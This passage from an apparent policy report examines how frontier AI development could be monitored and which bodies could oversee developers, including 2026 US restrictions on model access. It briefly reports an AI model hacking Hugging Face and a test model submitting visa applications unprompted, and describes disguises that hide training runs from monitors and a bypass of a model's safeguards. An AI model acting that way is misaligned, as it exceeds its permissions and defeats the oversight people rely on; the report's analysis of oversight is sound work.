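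The best disguise the researchers tried hid most five-minute periods, but over a whole day their method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small experiments, this disguise also required 1.9 to 3.7 times as much compute for the same result, which would be a heavy burden for a frontier developer. However, other work with a similar rhythm can trigger false alarms, and no one has yet shown that the method works on readings from a real data centre.

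The chips themselves could provide better evidence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes meters that would count a chip's operations, and techniques that would let a customer prove facts about its work without revealing code or data. Nvidia's H100 already has performance counters, but they are meant for finding faults, and Ansari considers them weak against someone determined to tamper with them. Secure meters might take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely. Even if chip companies had started in April 2026, the meters would not be widespread until late 2031 at the earliest.

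International agreements would be especially hard to verify. *The Closing Window* points out that governments may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. As a last resort, a state could switch its chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm they had no power, but it then couldn't use those chips for anything else.

None of these methods reveals much about how a developer uses a finished model. On a power meter, a few executives using an unreleased model to plan a political campaign would look much like customers asking a model for recipes. This is a serious gap for anyone worried about exclusive access. The developer has the relevant records, including test results and logs of who used the model and for what. An overseer could get them through compulsory reports, visits by outside experts, or employees who come forward.

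METR relied on internal records in its assessment of Anthropic, though the company could keep evidence out of the public version. Outsiders also need to know that the model they test is the one the developer uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes the authenticity of tests among its three verification goals, along with the location of chips and the absence of large training runs on them.

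Employees can report plans and secret projects that no meter would detect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore considers how to protect whistleblowers even when their government wants to silence them. *The Closing Window* suggests regular interviews with researchers, and notes that relatively few people can advance frontier AI, so a government might struggle to recruit them into a secret programme unnoticed. Both methods would become less useful if AI did most AI research.

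### Customers and downloaded models

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse because customers' requests pass through computers that it runs or rents. But the developer may not know who its customers are, as the fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's distillation case show. Someone planning an attack could also divide the work among several developers' models, so that each developer saw only a part that looked harmless.

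An overseer that read everyone's requests would detect more misuse but would greatly reduce privacy. Sastry and colleagues raised a similar concern about monitoring chips, and recommended excluding small-scale computing from oversight. A duty to report serious misuse would give an overseer less information but leave ordinary conversations private.

It is easy to see when a developer publishes a model's weights, but unless the developer has given notice, an overseer finds out at the same time as everyone else. According to *The Closing Window*, the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte. That fits on an ordinary hard drive and takes a little over two hours to download at one gigabit per second. From then on, no single company has a record of who is using the model.

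Cloud companies can still see the users who rent their chips, but users who own their chips can easily go unnoticed. Sixteen chips of the kind CoreWeave installed in 2024 could hold such a model and would draw about 24 kilowatts, roughly as much as two or three home electric car chargers, which wouldn't seem unusual to a power company. A location check might confirm that the chips were in the right country, but it wouldn't show what they were doing.

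At this point an overseer can no longer watch how the model is used and has to rely on tests and on signs of its effects. AISI and CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without knowing anything about the people who had downloaded it. Such tests can show defenders which kinds of attack to expect, but cannot identify an attacker. The other evidence comes from victims, security companies and the police, usually after the harm is done. A sudden increase in attacks may show that criminals have acquired a new capability, but investigators may never find out which model they used or who else has a copy.

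## Which regulators and other bodies could do the monitoring

No regulator receives all the records that developers, chip sellers and cloud companies hold. Six questions help to judge which body could do the monitoring. Can it get the information? Can it compel companies to answer? Do its staff understand what they receive? Can it act against the wishes of the companies and of the politicians who oversee it? Does its authority reach across borders? Would it survive a change of government?

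### The federal government in Washington

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2, is part of the US Commerce Department. Its staff know how to measure what a model can do, and they can test any open-weight model without permission. But no law requires developers to submit closed models for testing. A June 2026 presidential order invited developers to give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of hacking. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the arrangement is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

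The Commerce Department's export office, BIS, can attach conditions to licences, demand records and punish violations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its rules still apply to American chips after they reach other countries. However, its authority depends on an export, and an American company that trains a model in Texas for its own use exports nothing. BIS can therefore monitor the spread of chips abroad much better than it can monitor frontier AI development in the United States.

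A new president can undo either agency's work. In September 2024 Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that American companies had to tell their government about large data centres, frontier training runs, security measures and the results of safety tests. These duties rested on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked on his first day in office, in January 2025. In May 2025 BIS also dropped Biden's worldwide limits on chip exports, two days before companies had to comply with them.

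Congress could prevent this by writing the duties into law. Its committees can also subpoena documents and witnesses, which CAISI can't. But they have few technical experts of their own, and Leach's study of Senate hearings suggests that they rely heavily on the industry for advice. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* also describes Congress as at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that advances in the technology had made the House AI task force's proposals obsolete, and that consensus was "elusive".

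### California and New York

California has the most developed American law on frontier models. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and describe their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. All covered developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

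The large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. These summaries matter for exclusive access, which outsiders can hardly detect. But the office sees only the companies' summaries, and SB 53 does not require an outside audit of them.

The law's definition of an incident leaves large gaps. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer would not have to report the theft of a frontier model that hurt no one, even though such theft is one of the most important ways AI could spread. Loss of control over a model also counts only if someone is hurt, although developers must separately report a model that deceives them in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

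Only California's attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $30 billion in early 2026, or about $1 million every 18 minutes. The fine itself would hardly deter a company of that size, though a public lawsuit might.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets a higher maximum penalty, $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers. Unlike California's emergency office, the department has long experience of supervising rich companies, but neither agency began with a staff of AI specialists.

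Congress could pre-empt both laws by passing a federal law that overrides state rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the laws stand unless a court or Congress overturns them. Duball reported at the end of September 2026 that states were still legislating despite earlier attempts in Congress to stop them.

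### The EU's AI Office

Outside China, the European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal powers over frontier models. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

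The office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Such an order would not recall weights that people had already downloaded. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $30 billion, that is $900 million, or 900 times California's maximum for one violation.

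The AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models have kept their original dates, but developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone other parts of the Act. The rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that selects job applicants, would move from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products would move to August 2028.

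The AI Office has authority over foreign companies that put a model on the European market. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) cites critics who object that the Act imposes most of its obligations when a product enters the market. It also cites a mapping project which found that AI rules in general focus on deployment and use, after developers have made the main design choices. A developer that keeps its strongest model for internal use, or sells it only in the United States, may therefore give the AI Office little to inspect, though it would still have to send California its summaries.

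### Britain's institute and the September request

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has some of the best evaluators in any government, but it relies on developers' goodwill to see closed models before release. Events in September 2026 showed how easily it could lose this access.

That month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, and gave as another reason that "they're American companies".

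Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a set of American organisations. It then reportedly held back a second model, Claude Opus 5.5, in the same month (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The request also covered two models that OpenAI had launched on the same day as Opus 5.5.

The institute could still test models that were on general sale, as any customer could, but it lost the chance to test them before release, when a developer can still fix a weakness without exposing the public to it. It could not test Mythos 5.1 even as a customer. The institute had the same funding and skills as a month earlier, and Bloomberg describes it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, but it had no legal right to see the models and could not make the companies defy their own government.

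The White House had a reasonable motive, since every additional tester is another place a dangerous model could leak from. But if every country with frontier developers did the same, each government would have to take the others' word for what their companies had built.

The interruption was short. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment. Developers may now give the institute early access again or decline to, and Washington could repeat its request.

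### China's regulators

China's main AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if their public AI services could influence opinion. During an inspection, a provider must explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work, information that CAISI can only request.

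The measures don't apply to companies that develop and use AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The EU's rules have the same gap. China's measures mainly cover what models tell Chinese users. But China's government has enough informal power over its companies to go well beyond the written rules.

China's government could order DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai not to publish new weights, which no other government can do directly. It could also learn about a forthcoming release before anyone abroad. But foreign governments cannot rely on it to share what it learns, and a regulator that the Communist Party directs offers no protection against the Party concentrating power in its own hands.

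### What insiders and suppliers can see

Private parties often know things that no regulator does, but most of them also depend on the companies they would be watching.

*Independent evaluators* such as METR can see unreleased models and internal data if a developer invites them. They have the skill to notice when a benchmark is misleading, and they can compare several companies. But a developer may not invite back an evaluator whose findings embarrass it. Developers can also keep substantial control over what evaluators report, as with Anthropic's right to redact METR's findings.

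*Employees* know which warnings their managers have ignored. An OpenAI model's hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, set off much of the public alarm about AI in September 2026. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months earlier and the company had ignored them. A regulator with a trusted channel to those staff could have asked about their concerns before the hack.

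Employees also have reasons to keep quiet. Many own shares in their company, and a reputation for disloyalty could keep them from getting their next job. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against staff who report catastrophic dangers and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. However, its protection against retaliation covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who stumbles on a secret project must rely on more general laws.

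*Chip and cloud suppliers* can see a customer's computing capacity grow before a new model exists, and can cut the customer off, often faster than a court could. But they want to sell more, and if Microsoft raised the alarm about OpenAI, it would be reporting on a company it partly owns.

*Courts and investors* provide another way to compel answers. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack, and if the case proceeds, the claimants' lawyers may be able to demand internal documents. Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose important risks, and Anthropic's prospectus warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". However, lawsuits usually come after harm has occurred, and investors mainly want to know about risks to their money.

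### The accord on auditors and boards

Auditors and company boards became central to American policy on 29 September 2026. At the White House, Trump signed an accord with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of SpaceX. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord contains four voluntary steps. These include adopting strong internal controls and hiring an independent auditor to assess whether the controls work. A committee of each company's board is to review internal and external reports.

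The text is under 400 words long, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Under it, the controls should cover risks including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and companies should make sure their models don't hack other systems in unintended ways. It mentions no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", but safety advocates replied that this is not the same as enforceable, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

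The companies also helped write their own obligations. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, cites reports that Zuckerberg proposed and then drafted the accord. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign, so the accord doesn't cover two of the three largest cloud companies. Rugaber and colleagues note that the signatories were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to.

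Supporters can reply that an imperfect agreement is a start. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. A legislature could require audits more easily if the companies already had auditors and had decided what to show them.

Trump has since created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In October the task force told companies to report and fix rogue behaviour by their models immediately, after a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI firms. Because nobody was hurt, the incident would probably not have met the definition in SB 53, so the directive covers some cases that California's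 law misses.

It is unclear what would happen to a company that stayed silent. The task force's leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The meeting began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. One of the vice chairmen, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that defeat a model's safeguards).

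The Federal Trade Commission might be able to enforce the accord. It can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it could argue that a company did so by publicly promising an audit and never holding one. No case has tested this argument. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chairman of the task force, so the agency may be reluctant to sue members of a voluntary scheme he helps to run.

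In December the six companies each agreed to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month. Each also agreed to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a first meeting of its board committee by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

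These deadlines are in an awkward order, because the companies will hire auditors up to a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors are supposed to check. If the board committees meet in January, they may have a policy to read but no audit of whether anyone follows it.

An auditor can ask for logs, interview staff and test whether a control works, which gives it a closer view than most regulators have. But the company being audited pays the auditor and can choose a different one next year, which creates a conflict of interest. Financial auditors have the same conflict, and in 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. Nobody yet inspects AI auditors, and there is no agreed standard for what an AI audit must include.

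A board has more power over a developer than any outside evaluator, because it can demand any company document and dismiss the chief executive. That power may still be hard to use. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within a week. Directors also have a duty to look after the company, and usually depend on its executives for information. A board committee could be a good check on a reckless manager, but it is a poor one if the directors themselves want to beat rival developers.

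### How the candidates compare

| Body | Gets information | Can compel answers | Technical skill | Independence | Reach abroad | Survives a change of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Any open-weight model; closed ones if developers agree | No | High | Low, under the president | Any published model | Doubtful |
| BIS | Chip exports and some remote use | Yes, about exports | Better on chips than on models | Low, under the president | Wide, wherever American chips go | The office does, but its rules may not |
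| Congress | What its committees ask for | Yes, by subpoena | Limited | High from the president, lower from lobbyists | Little | Yes, though its priorities change |
| California and New York | Frameworks, incidents and, in California, risks from internal use | Partly, with small fines | Limited at first | High from Washington | Foreign firms active in the state | Yes, unless Washington overrides them |
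| EU AI Office | Models on the European market | Yes | Still unproven | Fairly high from American developers | Any firm that sells in the EU | Yes, without a new law |
| UK AISI | Any open-weight model; closed ones if developers agree | No | High | Fairly high, but access depends on others | Only with consent, for closed models | Doubtful |
| China's regulators | Public services in China, and more informally | Yes | Hard for outsiders to judge | None from the Party | Chinese developers' releases | No election to survive |
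| Independent evaluators | What a developer shows them | No | High | Partial, since they need invitations | Any willing developer | Yes |
| Auditors under the accord | What the company agrees to show | Not by law | Unknown | Low, since the company pays | The company's foreign sites, if it agrees | Only if the companies continue |
| Company boards | Everything, if they ask | Yes, within the company | Varies | Low | The whole company | Yes |
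| Employees | Plans and secret projects | No | High | Depends on legal protection | Wherever they work | Yes, but protection may not |
| Chip and cloud suppliers | Sales, rentals and computing use | By contract | High on hardware | Low, since they profit from customers | Wide | Yes |

The bodies best able to understand a frontier model mostly lack the power to demand access to one. Pairing them with bodies that have that power could help. The AI Act lets the AI Office appoint independent experts to test a model, which would give an evaluator legal backing that METR did not have at Anthropic. Congress could similarly give CAISI a legal right of access. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues favour dividing oversight among many institutions that check one another, partly to keep any of them from gaining too much power. A divided system is also harder for a new president to dismantle. But it costs companies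 more, and each body may assume that another is monitoring the dangerous part.

None of these combinations would let the United States or China check the other's laboratories. That would require an international body, and the usual model for one is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

### What nuclear inspectors can count

The IAEA's inspections rest on bookkeeping. A plant declares how much nuclear material it had at the start of a period, how much arrived and how much left. Inspectors measure what is there at the end, and calculate

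material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100 and ships 90. It should have 510. If inspectors find 498, 12 kilograms are missing. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough that someone might be able to make a bomb, so its inspectors would want an explanation quickly.

If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and the measurements could be wrong by 1%, inspectors cannot rule out a loss of 80 kilograms from the books alone, and that is ten times the amount that matters. They therefore also use seals, cameras and unannounced visits, and wipe surfaces for tiny particles that can reveal whether a plant has enriched uranium beyond the level it declared.

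AI inspectors could keep similar records of chips. A data centre that had 50,000 chips, received 10,000 and retired 5,000 should have 55,000. Chips would be easier to control than nuclear equipment in one respect because their supply is more concentrated. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

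The same sum does not work for a model's weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original unchanged. The inspectors would find one model both before and after the theft, whereas a theft of plutonium would leave a smaller stock. They also could not count a training method that an engineer remembers.

Nuclear inspectors also have fixed quantities to look for. Eight kilograms of plutonium matters as much today as it did thirty years ago, while the number of operations needed for a given AI capability falls at least several-fold a year by most estimates. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, and weapons generally use about 90%, so a measurement can help separate civilian from military work. No similar measurement separates a model that repairs software from one that attacks it, because the same weights can do both. Inspectors would have to know who was using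 them and for what.

### An atomic agency for AI

Belfield's paper, posted in July 2025, contains one of the fuller plans for an International AI Agency. Like the IAEA, the agency would set safety standards, monitor whether countries and companies follow them, and spread the benefits of the technology. Spreading the benefits is meant to attract countries that have no frontier developers and would otherwise gain little from joining.

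The agency would grow in five phases. National institutes would first test new frontier models and then share data and methods through an international network. Governments would next agree on common safeguards at AI summits. The agency would then check compliance, at first only by comparing what companies had promised with what they published. In the last phase, it would try out inspections of data centres. Belfield stresses that the IAEA also started small. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and it now has 178 member states.

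A second treaty would give countries an incentive to join by letting only those that followed the agency's safeguards import the most advanced chips. The Non-Proliferation Treaty supports the IAEA's inspections in a similar way. The idea's strength is that these chips would also be the main thing worth monitoring.

One of the critics' three main objections is that governments don't agree about the danger of AI the way they did about nuclear weapons when the IAEA began in 1957. Belfield replies that governments already agree on more than critics suppose, and that tests of new models will provide the missing evidence. Tests have since produced a good deal of evidence on hacking. In September 2026 the United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents.

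Two governments can agree that a technology is dangerous and still refuse to let inspectors in. Rugaber and colleagues report that, after the agreement with China, Trump explained why he had not wanted to go further, saying, "I didn’t want to do anything, because we’re leading." More evidence of AI's power could make a leader more determined to stay ahead.

Belfield responds to another objection, that inspectors cannot hold or weigh AI because it is software. He argues, much as Sastry and colleagues do, that frontier training takes place on physical hardware, and that an agency could monitor it as the IAEA monitors uranium enrichment. He accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved greatly or if developers could spread a training run across many sites. Algorithms have improved greatly, so the agency would be better suited to monitoring the leading developers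 than to stopping powerful AI from spreading.

Some critics also say the IAEA itself has failed. Belfield counters that most assessments find it remarkably successful, but its record only partly supports him. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until after the 1991 Gulf War, and its discovery led to wider inspection powers. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. Inspectors could warn the world about North Korea, but they couldn't make it stop. An AI agency might have less time to raise the alarm, because a state that expelled its inspectors could start a training run on chips it already had.

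Events since Belfield wrote have also set back the first steps of his plan. He expected national institutes to cooperate more and more closely, but a request from the US government in September interrupted even the British institute's access. He also hoped the 2025 Paris summit would help develop common safeguards, but Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" there.

American chip policy now works against the incentive too. The November 2026 rule on rented chips restricts companies headquartered in China whatever their safety record, so a Chinese developer cannot gain access by accepting inspections. To create that incentive, the United States would have to offer chips it now withholds for military and economic reasons, and the offer will be worth less as China's own chips improve.

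A less intrusive design might be easier to agree on. Belfield compares his agency with an earlier proposal for an International AI Organisation, which would certify whole countries instead of inspecting individual companies and data centres. The proposal is based on how international bodies assess national rules on aviation safety and money laundering. Each government would inspect its own developers, and the organisation would judge whether it did so properly. Foreign inspectors would have less reason to enter sensitive laboratories, but they would have to trust the national regulator's account of what it found.

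This design also needs a capable national regulator in every important country. The EU could use its AI Office, and China its Cyberspace Administration. The United States has most of the leading developers, but no federal agency there has a general legal power to demand and inspect their models.

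## Can oversight itself concentrate power? US model access in 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced one of the most capable American models off the market for 19 days and limited initial access to another, although no federal agency had general legal power to license AI models. These events test the worry that oversight can itself concentrate power.

### Anthropic's list and the president's order

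Anthropic alone made the first decisions, and organisations it left out could not appeal to anyone else. It chose about 50 original Project Glasswing partners in April and about 150 more, in over 15 countries, in June. It explained its choices only in general terms, saying that a successful attack on any partner's software could be catastrophic and estimating that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The partners added in June also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

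In early May the White House was already considering an order under which technology executives and officials would design a way to vet new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). A draft from that month gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its release. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm.

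President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government networks and spies on foreign ones, decides how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The tests used to measure this are classified. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before any other "trusted partners" receive it, and may choose those partners together with the government.

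All of this is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. But the disclaimer about licences covers only the order's section on frontier models, and the government kept its powers under other laws. It used one of those powers ten days later.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against misuse, while Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June the company received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

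Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider and a Glasswing partner, had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws, and their report had reached the government. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no specific reasons and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally.

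Anthropic then tried the same tasks on eight other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that all eight, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write code to exploit one of the flaws, as Fable 5 had done. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risk that other public models didn't pose, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). Without seeing the government's evidence, outsiders cannot rule out that it knew of something worse.

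Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The company also promised government testers earlier access to its models, staff to work alongside them and "a significant compute allocation". It said these promises partly continued earlier cooperation, and it isn't clear which of them officials had asked for. A company would find it hard to refuse such requests when the government has just switched off its main new product.

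### Approved customers for GPT-5.6 Sol

On the day that Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol to only a small group of customers. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had requested the limit and that it had told the government who was taking part. O'Brien reports that the administration had approved the roughly 20 customers, none of whom OpenAI named. McNeal (2026) recounts in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that Sam Altman reportedly told his staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

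These descriptions imply different amounts of government power. If officials only received a list, OpenAI still chose the customers, but if they approved each customer, they had a veto. Altman's reported words reached the public second-hand, but they are good evidence for a veto because he had little reason to exaggerate the government's role to his own employees.

OpenAI judged that the model did not cross the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. It complied anyway, and wrote that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

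Citing two people familiar with the matter, CNBC reported on 17 July that the White House was now dictating who could use the newest models (reprinted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). One person said that Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, would need explicit government approval for their partners in future. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said that decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

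Both accounts could be literally true, because a company that fears another directive may formally decide to do whatever officials prefer. But the prediction about future partner lists rested on one anonymous source, and later releases only partly matched it.

### A framework that few have read

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the August deadline and went through it with invited companies on 4 August, but did not publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who spoke to reporters. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review. During the 30 days, only some employees may use the model, and there must be detailed logs of who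 does.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked for its release in September (Gold 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*), and Democrats in Congress pressed for answers in October. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and it was unclear which models it covered, who had seen it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*, Lawfare). The White House's cyber office has since declined to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

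When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, it at first limited access to businesses. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that it was the company's first model to cross the "critical" threshold. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper version to individual subscribers and businesses on the same day (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). This looked much more like an ordinary product launch than the June preview had. The government may still have reviewed the models beforehand, because the order doesn't require either side to announce a review.

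In November and December, no published federal rule determined when a closed model could go on sale. The order and the framework were voluntary, as was September's accord on auditors and boards. California and the European Union required disclosures and risk assessments, but developers didn't need their permission to launch. The federal government could still use export controls again.

| Period and models | Who decided on access | By what criteria | Were they public? | Who could hear an appeal? |
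|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to June, Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Importance and security of the partner | In outline | Nobody outside Anthropic |
| 12 to 30 June, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The Commerce Department | An unspecified security concern | No | Officials in private talks, or a court in a slow and uncertain case |
| 26 June to July, GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI and the administration | Unknown | No | Officials in private talks |
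| From August, covered models | Developers and officials | State-of-the-art capability and security risk | Not officially | Nobody named in the order |
| November, GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI, as far as the public knows | OpenAI's own safety policy | Largely | Nobody outside OpenAI |

From April to July, control over model access shifted from a company's managers towards a few officials, and by November some of it had apparently shifted back. Few people took part at any point. The order involves half a dozen agencies and White House offices, but their heads all answer to the president.

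Customers have more ways to resist a company than to resist a government. At launch, Anthropic silently switched Fable 5 users to a weaker model if it suspected them of distillation. Researchers protested, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days later, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). Users who were still unhappy could go to a competitor, but a government can restrict all the competitors in its territory at once.

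### A licence without a law

The Center for American Progress concludes that the steps together amounted to a licensing system, though no single step created one. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, agrees in *What Should Be Done* (2026) and adds that even the administration didn't seem to know what a developer had to do to satisfy it. The evidence of a licensing system is strong for June and July, when officials stopped one developer's sales and apparently vetted another's customers, but much weaker for November.

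Just Security, a law and policy publication, argues that the president could not lawfully have ordered mandatory licensing without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly have stopped him. The Constitution may also be an obstacle. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) classifies restrictions on open release or on access through a developer's service as prior restraint, an official limit on speech before publication that American courts rarely accept.

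A voluntary arrangement avoids most of these obstacles. If a company agrees to a request, a judge has no order to strike down, and the company's disappointed customers would struggle to show that the government had broken any law. The government could also threaten export controls. These are compulsory, but they are almost as hard to challenge because the 2018 law behind them exempts decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging a federal agency. A company can still argue that a decision violates the Constitution.

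### What the restrictions were for

Security is a serious reason to limit access. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 severe flaws within weeks, and criminals with the same model could have found many of them too. Starting with limited access is safer because officials can widen it later but can't undo what an attacker has learned. Governments may also have secret intelligence about who is trying to steal or misuse a model. If they published their tests in full, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold.

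Even critics accept part of the case for government restrictions. The Stimson Center, a foreign policy think tank, grants that a temporary restriction may have been right for a first-of-its-kind model like Mythos. The Center for American Progress thinks another administration might have taken similar action against Anthropic's models. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

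Stimson mainly objects that restrictions concentrate control in a few companies and agencies but gain little time, because open-weight models catch up within months. It would rather put the money and attention into repairing software faster. Instead, the administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the agency that protects civilian government networks. Stimson also thinks the June directive may push other countries towards Chinese models.

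Restriction and repair can go together, since Glasswing limited access in order to get software repaired. But Anthropic reported in June that partners could now find flaws faster than anyone could verify and fix them. At that point, adding repair staff will help more than extending exclusive access by a few weeks. The directive did badly by this standard because it took Mythos 5 away from defenders for two weeks, although they could still use Anthropic's older models. The specific technique that prompted the directive also worked on models that remained on sale.

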